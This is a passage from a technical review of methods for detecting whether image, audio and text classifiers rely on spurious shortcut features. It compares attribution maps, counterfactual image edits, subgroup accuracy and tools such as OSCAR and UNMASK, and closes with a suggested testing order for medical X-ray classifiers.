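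They scored each map by the share of the planted feature's pixels that ranked in the map's top 10% by credit. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but less well on the bright lines, which its image regions did not fit closely. Attri-Net, a classifier that produces a map in the course of classifying an image, had the most balanced results. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model relied on the planted feature, much as in the 2022 study. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking ordinary networks.

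However, they scored only images whose predicted class changed when they added or removed the planted feature. This guarantees that the feature mattered, but it excludes the case in which maps are most likely to fail. Under the OR rule, a diseased patient's X-ray would never be scored, while a healthy patient's would contain only one sufficient feature, the tag, so even occlusion would give it full credit.

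Some results at 100% are missing because no prediction changed, although the AUC of almost 1 suggests the classifiers relied heavily on the planted feature. Requiring the predicted label to change can evidently exclude models with a strong shortcut.

A similar experiment with sound also succeeded. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, added a cough to the recordings labelled "happy" in a set of emotional speech. The AUC for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943. To explain a prediction, they cut the recording into pieces of a tenth of a second and collected the model's output for 3,000 versions, each with a random 20–40% of the pieces silenced. They then fitted a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the output from which pieces were silenced. The pieces that helped most with this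 prediction got the most credit. The method located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92.

This was easier than in the X-ray case for two reasons. First, the genuine evidence was fairly weak. A model trained without coughs reached only 0.761, so the voice alone would often not have been enough. Second, the method hides many pieces at once. If the cough and a cheerful word each occupied one piece, about 290 of the 3,000 versions would lack both, and the output would fall even under an OR rule, which hiding one piece at a time would miss.

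There was also a mild false alarm here. In the example Bolaños and colleagues show, most of the attribution for the model trained on the original recordings went to the word "great", but some went to the cough. They suggest that the cough affected the model's output because there were few coughs in its training data. The cat and dog networks responded similarly to an unfamiliar watermark.

Cardozo and colleagues took the person out of the test. They trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, on simple pictures of shapes, and made maps with integrated gradients. A further classifier then learned to tell from a single map which kind of network had produced it. They tested it on maps from 60 networks that it had not seen in training, where guessing would be right half of the time. For a small square in the corner of pictures from a dataset called dSprites, the results were:

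| Picture | Square present | Square absent |
|---|---|---|
| Shape that went with the square in training | 90% | 84% |
| Another shape | 92% | 59% |

On another dataset, 3dshapes, the classifier was right every time, even for pictures of unrelated shapes without the square. People could not see any sign of the shortcut in those attribution maps.

This is good evidence that maps can contain information about a shortcut even when they look ordinary, but it is less clear that anyone could use that information. The classifier learned from the maps of 140 networks whose status was already known, and a hospital with one model would have no such set of maps to learn from. The classifier may also have relied on side effects of training on an easier dataset, such as a different texture in the maps, rather than on the attribution given to the square.

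The most important difference between the studies is whether the genuine feature was enough to predict the label in the scored images.

| Study | Planted feature in training | Was the genuine feature enough by itself? | Result for the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues (2022) | In one class | Unclear | Showed a known tag, but also gave false alarms |
| Clark and colleagues | On 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | Often (AUROC 0.86 without watermarks) | Hardly distinguished useful from useless watermarks |
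| Sun and colleagues | On 0–100% of positive images | Not in the images they scored | SHAP found the tag |
| Bolaños and colleagues | In "happy" recordings | Often not (AUC 0.76 without coughs) | Found most coughs |
| Cardozo and colleagues | In one class | Unclear | A trained classifier could detect the shortcut |

The clearest successes in locating a planted feature came when the genuine feature was weak or insufficient. The patched ships in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* are one example, because nothing in a picture of a ship except the patch supports the answer "dog". This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in their methods and kinds of data.

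The 90% in Cardozo and colleagues' table is the closest result to a counterexample. Those pictures contained both the square and the shape it was paired with, and the maps revealed the shortcut almost as often as when the square was on another shape. To tell whether the maps succeeded with two sufficient features, we would need to know how often the same networks recognised the shape without the square.

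## Direct tests of whether a model relies on a spurious feature

The simplest way to learn whether a network recognises a shape without its usual square is to show it the shape without the square. Similarly, anyone who can edit the hospital tag out of an X-ray and run the classifier again can measure the tag's effect on the output without using an attribution map.

### The four combinations

Suppose a tester has X-rays of healthy patients with no tag, and X-rays of diseased patients with both a lesion and a tag. Four edits are useful:

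- Adding the tag to a healthy patient's X-ray tests whether the tag is sufficient.
- Removing the tag from a diseased patient's X-ray tests whether it is necessary there.
- Removing the lesion but keeping the tag tests whether the tag can carry the label once the lesion is gone.
- Removing both tests for a third sufficient feature, such as the contrast of the specialist hospital's scanner.

The table gives the output before and after each edit for the five possible models.

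| Model | Add tag to healthy | Remove tag from diseased | Remove lesion, keep tag | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion only | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Tag only | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| OR rule | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| AND rule | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Weighted sum | 0 → 0.4 | 1 → 0.6 | 1 → 0.4 | 1 → 0 |

If a tester only removes tags from diseased patients' X-rays, the OR rule passes because its outputs match those of the lesion-only rule. It also passes if the tester removes both features, or adds a tag to a diseased patient's X-ray that had none. Only edits that produce an X-ray with a tag and no lesion reveal that the rule relies on the tag. A tester can tell the first four rules apart by both adding the tag to healthy patients' X-rays and removing it from diseased patients' X-rays.

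Erasing the lesion from a tagged X-ray and adding the tag to a healthy one both produce an image with a tag and no lesion, but the edits can go wrong in different ways. A pasted tag may look fake, and an erased lesion may leave traces of disease. If the classifier labels both images "diseased", neither flaw is a likely explanation for the result.

These tests can also disagree. A classifier might ignore the tag but accept the scanner's contrast as a substitute for the lesion. Its answer would stay "diseased" when the lesion is removed, just as it would if the classifier relied on the tag. But it would also stay "diseased" when both the lesion and the tag are removed, and adding the tag to a healthy X-ray from another hospital would change nothing. The tag's effect is therefore the difference between the output with only the lesion removed and the output with both removed.

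Recording the logit as well as the label helps, because removing the tag may still lower the logit when saturation hides the tag's effect on the probability.

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, sort photographs into the same four combinations. Their tool, SPIRE, takes photographs that contain both a target object and some other object, erases the other object, and counts how often the prediction changes. For a tennis racket detector, erasing the people changed 63% of the predictions. SPIRE ranks every pair of objects by this percentage. But it tests only whether the other object is necessary for the prediction, so a classifier that follows a strict OR rule would score 0 and its shortcut would rank at the bottom.

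Plumb and colleagues also report two differences in accuracy, measured on unedited photographs, that would catch it. The recall gap is the accuracy on photographs with both objects minus the accuracy on those with only the target. The hallucination gap is the accuracy on photographs with neither object minus the accuracy on those with only the other object. In percentage points, the rules would give:

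| Rule | Recall gap | Hallucination gap |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0 | 0 |
| Other object only | 100 | 100 |
| OR | 0 | 100 |
| AND | 100 | 0 |

The racket detector found 86.6% of the rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in photographs without, a recall gap of 45.4 points. Its hallucination gap, the difference in false-positive rates between racket-free photographs with and without people, was only 0.5 points. The detector was therefore closer to an AND rule, in which a person makes the model more likely to detect a racket that is present but seldom triggers a detection alone.

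The model behaved differently on one of the photographs shown. It missed the racket when the player was removed, but still reported a racket when only the racket was removed. Both edits were needed to identify this tag-only pattern. The gradient map, however, could lead a viewer to think that the model ignored the player.

### Controls

An edit can change the output only because the picture looks strange. One control is to test the same edits on a model trained on data without the spurious feature, or on data where the feature is unrelated to the label.

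In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a COVID-19 detector on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so position markers and the framing of the chest could give away the label. The detector scored 99.1% on new images from the same two sources. The team then erased the signs of COVID-19 from positive images and kept everything else. The detector classified only 5.5% of the 2,774 edited images as negative.

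A control detector, trained on positive and negative images from a single source, scored 76.0% on the edited images and 74.4% on the original test set. Because it did about as well on both, poor editing is unlikely to explain the 5.5%. The experiment doesn't show which of the remaining cues the biased detector used. To find that out, the team would have had to erase the markers too.

Another control is to paste a neutral object in the same place, such as a grey rectangle or scrambled letters with the tag's size and brightness. If the classifier also predicts "diseased" with the rectangle, it may have learned that anything bright in that corner is a sign of disease, which is still a shortcut. Or the unfamiliar object may just disturb it, as the watermark slightly disturbed the cat and dog networks that had never seen one. Testing the control model on the same images helps to distinguish these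 explanations, because an object that is merely unfamiliar should affect both models.

A third control is to run the editing software without requesting an edit. If the classifier's output changes anyway, the software itself causes at least that much of any later effect.

Realistic edits are hard to make because an editor trained on hospital images learns the same correlations as the classifier. When Pérez-García and colleagues used an older editor, LANCE, to remove a collapsed lung, it also removed the chest drain, so the edited image could not be used to test whether the drain alone is enough for the classifier to predict a collapsed lung.

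RadEdit uses two masks to remove a collapsed lung from an X-ray without removing the drain. It turns the X-ray into noise and then removes the noise in small steps, guided by the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process". The prompt acts only inside the "edit" mask, which covers the collapsed lung. After every step, the program restores the original content of the "keep" mask, which covers the drain. The rest of the image can change so that no seam appears at the edges. A separate model that compares images with text then discards edits that don't match the prompt.

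The team used this method to make 628 X-rays with a drain and no collapsed lung. The real test set had 16 such images. A classifier that scored 93.3% on the ordinary test set scored 17.9% on the new X-rays. The control model, which had also learned to outline drains and collapsed lungs, fell from 93.7% to 81.7%. The team attributes that smaller drop to a mild remaining shortcut, but traces of the erased disease could also contribute.

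In about four cases out of five, the drain or something else left in the picture was enough for the first classifier to predict a collapsed lung. We would expect this result from either an OR rule or a rule that uses only the drain. To tell the two rules apart, the team would need to erase the drains from X-rays that do show a collapsed lung.

### Generated counterfactuals

Some spurious features, such as a patient's sex, the make of the scanner and the direction of the X-ray beam, can't be masked out because they affect most of the image. For these, a generative model can generate a counterfactual image, which shows how the same patient's X-ray would look if the feature were different.

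In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) tested this using the direction of the X-ray beam as the spurious feature. The beam usually passes from back to front through patients who can stand, while it passes from front to back through those too ill to stand. The team selected X-rays to create ten levels of correlation between beam direction and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). At the strongest level, 81.0% of the back-to-front images showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of the front-to-back images.

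The researchers trained effusion classifiers at each of ten levels of bias, generated the opposite view of every test image, and counted how often the prediction changed. It changed for 11% of the images at the weakest level and 47% at the strongest. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 at every level. As a control, they flipped and slightly distorted the images without changing the view, and the rate of changed predictions stayed flat as the bias grew. This is good evidence that the classifiers relied on the view, or on features correlated with it.

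A single rate of change combines the effects of adding the spurious feature and removing it. If the test set has equal numbers of all four combinations of disease and spurious feature, switching the spurious feature changes the OR rule's answer on every image without the disease and the AND rule's answer on every image with it, so both rules get a rate of 50%. Reporting the rate separately for each starting combination would distinguish the two rules using the same test results.

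The quality of the edits also depends on what the generator has to change. It switched the view successfully in over 99% of images, but it was less reliable with effusions. Xing and colleagues had six independent classifiers judge the same edited images, and the share with a successfully switched effusion ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%. A generator like this can test whether the view is a shortcut, but it isn't ready for the test that removes the lesion and keeps the tag. If most lesions remain after the edit, an answer of "diseased" is little evidence that the classifier relies on the tag.

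An edited image can look realistic and still be a bad test of whether a model relies on a spurious feature. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added one finding at a time to normal chest X-rays and checked whether classifiers also raised their predictions for other findings. Two radiology readers judged 800 edited images and found 93% realistic. For the six findings the team kept, the requested finding was present in 89–99% of cases.

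All four classifiers changed their predictions for findings the edits were not meant to change, which the team interprets as shortcut learning. However, the edits also unintentionally produced an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the images edited for most other findings, and in 92% of those edited for fluid in the lungs. A classifier that reported an enlarged heart in those images was therefore often correct. This kind of test requires checking what else an edit changed, as well as whether the edited image looks real.

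*PRISM* (2025) includes an example in which the genuine feature is removed and the spurious one is kept. A classifier continued to detect support devices, such as tubes, after an image editor had removed them, probably because devices and pleural effusion occur together in the data and the classifier used effusion as evidence of a device. After retraining with edited images, the classifier gave the right answer, but it might have done so by recognising traces of the editing.

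Xing and colleagues guard against this by using one generator for the training images and another for the test. In a separate experiment at the strongest bias, adding generated opposite views to the training set lowered the rate of changed predictions from 59.3% to 11.5%. Duplicating the rarer combinations lowered it only to 46.8%.

### Natural conflict images and accuracy by subgroup

If nobody can edit the feature convincingly, researchers can instead sort real test images by label and spurious feature and report the accuracy for each group. The lowest figure, the worst-group accuracy, can be far below the average. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* describes a ResNet-50 trained to recognise blond hair on 10,000 faces, where all but 25 of the blond people were of one sex and all but 25 of the rest were of the other. Its accuracy was 68% on a balanced test set but 21% in the worst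 group.

Checking whether a network has information about the spurious feature does not show whether the network relies on it. In the same work, a simple formula could predict a person's sex from the biased network's last layer with an AUC of 0.982. A network trained on nearly balanced data did much better on its worst group, but the AUC was still 0.972. The two networks held almost the same information about sex but used it differently.

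Conflict images are usually scarce. If a classifier misclassifies 8 of the 16 real X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 25% to 75%. A tester needs 59 images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error when the true error rate is 5%. A one-sided mixture contains no conflict images, so someone would have to collect them, for instance by asking the specialist hospital for X-rays of healthy people it has screened.

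These patients may also differ from others in more than the tag. Someone with a drain and no collapsed lung probably had a collapsed lung recently, and the X-ray may still show signs of it. Low accuracy in this group could therefore come from difficult cases rather than a shortcut. Editing avoids this problem because it compares two versions of the same patient's X-ray, but it can introduce artefacts. A result found with both methods is much more convincing than one found with either alone.

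### OSCAR

All of these tests require the user to suspect a particular feature in advance. With OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, the user still has to name an attribute, such as sex or hospital, and have its value for each image, but doesn't need to know where it shows in the image.

OSCAR compares three models. The test model is the one suspected of relying on a spurious attribute. The balanced model learns the same task from data in which that attribute is roughly unrelated to the label, and the attribute model learns to predict the attribute itself. For each model, OSCAR makes attribution maps for a balanced test set, divides them into regions, and ranks the regions in each image by average attribution. It then takes each region's median rank across all the images.

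If the test model uses the attribute, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's. But two models could both favour the centre of the picture for innocent reasons. OSCAR therefore uses the balanced model's ranking to predict each of the other two by linear regression, and keeps only what is left over:

$$\rho=\text{corr}(e_{\text{test}},\,e_{\text{attribute}}),$$

where each e is the part of a ranking that the balanced model's ranking doesn't explain.

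For models trained on strongly biased sets of faces, chest X-rays or brain scans, ρ was between 0.76 and 0.97. When the share of conflict images in training rose to 40%, ρ fell towards zero for the chest X-rays and below zero for the faces, while worst-group accuracy rose. Changing the random starting weights had little effect on ρ.

The best evidence that the highlighted regions mattered comes from changing their weight inside the network. The team reduced it and increased the weight of regions linked to the real task. For the ResNet-50 trained on faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75%. When they used shuffled regions instead, it stayed at 21% on average. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose only from 26% to 30% for one network and fell from 35% to 33% for another, perhaps because signs of a patient's sex are spread over the whole chest.

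OSCAR could still miss a tag under the OR rule. Suppose the maps give the tag credit only when there is no lesion. In a balanced test set, the tag would then get credit in only a quarter of the images. The median rank would depend on the other three quarters, so the corner containing the tag would get an ordinary rank. The experiments don't test this because they use a person's sex, which is an attribute of every picture, whereas a tag can be absent. Calculating the rankings from the conflict images alone would avoid the problem, and the method allows this. OSCAR also needs pictures that line up, so it would work poorly for a tag whose position varies.

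### Segment Attribution Tables

In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) pool maps by object name instead of position. A segmentation program finds named parts of each picture, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The method calculates the average credit per pixel in each part, ranks the parts within each picture, and averages the results over the dataset. A watermark therefore counts as one feature even if it appears in a different corner each time.

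When a feature appears in few images, its average depends heavily on how images without it are counted. One method averages only over images in which the program found the feature. The other averages over all images and counts a missing feature as zero. If a tenth of the images have a tag, the tag's average under the second method is a tenth of its average under the first, so a rare shortcut could easily be missed.

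The main test used horses and zebras, with watermarks on a varying share of the zebras in the training set (the one-sided mixture). The watermark began to stand out in the tables when about 15% of the zebras had one. Accuracy was a weaker signal, differing by only 3.6 percentage points between test pictures with and without watermarks even when 25% of the zebras had one. In the most extreme case, the difference was 50 points because the network had learned only the watermark.

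Hinns and Martens conclude that the tables reveal shortcuts that accuracy can hide. However, their accuracy test left out the most informative pictures, horses with watermarks. These must have been missing from the watermarked test set, because a network that followed only the watermark scored 100% on it. The comparison therefore tests whether the watermark is necessary for recognizing zebras, and a network with an OR rule, which accepts either the watermark or the zebra's own features, passes. A few horses with watermarks might have exposed the shortcut as early as the tables did.

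The result is evidence against the idea that maps work only when the genuine feature is weak. When 15–25% of the zebras were watermarked, the networks recognised most zebras without a watermark, yet the watermark ranked high in the maps for pictures with both a zebra and a watermark. Its bright, sharp letters may partly explain the high rank, but they alone can't explain why the rank rose with the share of watermarked zebras.

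Pooling maps removes noise but doesn't correct bias. If every map of an X-ray with both features assigns zero attribution to the tag, the tag's average over a thousand such maps is also zero. The method can also rank only the parts that the segmentation program finds. In the zebra test, the researchers added "watermark" to the list of parts themselves, so the test doesn't show that the tables would reveal something nobody had thought of.

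### UNMASK and counterfactual alignment

For text, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for suspects as well. Their main task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains *never*". It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
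2. The program keeps the patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
3. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but the correct label contradicts it, and checks whether the classifier gives the pattern's label more often than when the pattern is absent.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a different model checks the rewriting. The program then measures how far the probability of the pattern's label falls.

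Ten patterns survived the second step. The fourth step confirmed nine of them for the classifier BERT and six for another classifier, RoBERTa. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by about 10 in the data, but neither classifier relied on it according to this test.

The third step is the right one for catching an OR rule because it uses conflict examples, but a one-sided mixture contains none. The fourth step can miss an OR rule because it rewrites examples that contain the pattern, including many in which the genuine evidence supports the same label. Rewriting those wouldn't change the rule's output. If a tenth of the rewritten examples are conflicts and the probability falls by 25 points in each, the average fall is 2.5 points, which is below the method's threshold of 3.

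Redundancy may also explain why, on film reviews, the method found that the classifier relied on none of the 13 sentiment-related patterns tested. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this result correct because the task measures sentiment words. But a sentiment classifier surely uses sentiment words. The rewriting had to preserve each review's opinion, so other words still supported the label and the output hardly changed. If so, the classifier could have used the patterns without needing them.

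Another test uses the classifier itself to determine how to alter a picture. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) change a picture in the direction that lowers the classifier's output, until the output has fallen by 0.6 or stops falling. They then run classifiers for other attributes on the altered picture. When they built a "smiling" classifier that added 0.3 times the output of an "arched eyebrows" classifier, the eyebrow output on an example face fell almost as much as the smile output (a ratio of 0.97). With the original smile classifier, the ratio was 0.01.

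This method has an advantage under an OR rule because the output can't fall by 0.6 unless both the lesion and the tag fade, and a tag detector would register the tag fading. But Cohen and colleagues take the direction of change from the gradient at the original image, which is zero under a strict OR rule and so gives no direction. The method also needs a classifier for each suspected attribute and an image generator that can draw the feature, which may be difficult for a small tag.

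### An order of work for a mixed training set

For someone with a trained classifier and a mixed training set, the following order puts the cheapest and most informative steps first.

1. **Count the combinations.** Count the training and test images with both features, each feature alone and neither. An empty group shows which behaviour the data leave open. In a one-sided mixture it is the tagged healthy patients.
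2. **Measure each group.** Report the average output and the accuracy for each combination. Try to fill an empty test group with about 60 or more real images from elsewhere.
3. **Edit the images.** Add the tag to healthy patients' X-rays and remove it from diseased patients' X-rays, with a neutral object and a control model for comparison. If the lesion can be erased convincingly, make the other two edits as well. When there is already a suspect, this should come before any maps.
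4. **Use maps to look for other suspects.** Choose images in which the genuine feature is missing but the classifier still gives the label. Healthy patients wrongly labelled "diseased" are the best source.
5. **Test every suspect** from the maps by repeating the edits in step 3.
6. **Retrain if necessary.** Add images of the missing combination, then repeat the tests.

The choice of images in step 4 follows from the OR rule. In an image without a lesion, the tag is the only sufficient feature, so even occlusion attributes the full prediction to it. Images of confirmed disease are the worst choice, although people display them most often.

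If there are no false positives, the tester can cover the lesion in diseased patients' X-rays and keep those that the classifier still labels "diseased". Something else in these X-rays must be sufficient for that label, and a map of the covered X-ray is more likely to show it. The cover could itself look like a lesion to the classifier, so the tester can first check whether placing the same cover on healthy X-rays changes their label. A tool that lists several sufficient regions, such as MULTEX, can help find the other feature without covering the lesion.

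Edited images can create a new shortcut in step 6. Plumb and colleagues point out that if every picture with a grey box has the same label, the box perfectly predicts that label. Where they can, they add equal numbers of edited pictures with and without the target object. The repeated tests should use real images, or images edited with a different tool from the one used for the training pictures.
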